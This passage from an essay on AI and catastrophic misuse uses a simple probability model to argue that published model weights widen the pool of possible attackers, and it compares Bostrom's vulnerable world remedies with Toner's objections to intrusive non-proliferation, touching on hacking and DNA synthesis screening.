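If m is one in a million (an invented figure) and 10,000 people are able to do it, the chance of at least one attacker is 1 per cent. With a million people the chance is 63 per cent, and with a hundred million the expected number of attackers is about a hundred. A scarce input protects people by keeping N, the number able to do it, small. Published weights can increase N very quickly if skill was the only thing most people lacked.

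The safe size of N depends on how much damage each attacker can do. Bostrom also considers a world where bombs are only moderately easy to make, and five semi-skilled people need a year to build one clumsy bomb. He thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology exists.

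Bostrom sees four ways to make such a world safe: restrict the technology, change what people want, police them extremely effectively, or establish effective global government. He thinks the first two hold limited promise, which leaves options that involve far more surveillance than most people would accept today. Toner opposes lasting non-proliferation partly because it would lead to intrusive control over ordinary computers. Both think such a policy would be intrusive, but they disagree about whether the danger could ever be great enough to justify it.

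AI does not yet make mass destruction as easy as Bostrom's imagined nuclear bomb, which anyone could build from materials like glass and batteries. Hacking comes closest, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and a model. But a software company can repair the flaw the attacker uses, while no similar repair would protect a city from a nuclear bomb. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a place to work. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that laboratories do not buy their own machines, which would be much milder than mass surveillance. Small DNA-making machines are already on the market. If they become good enough to replace the suppliers, screening DNA orders will protect people no better than counting chips does now.
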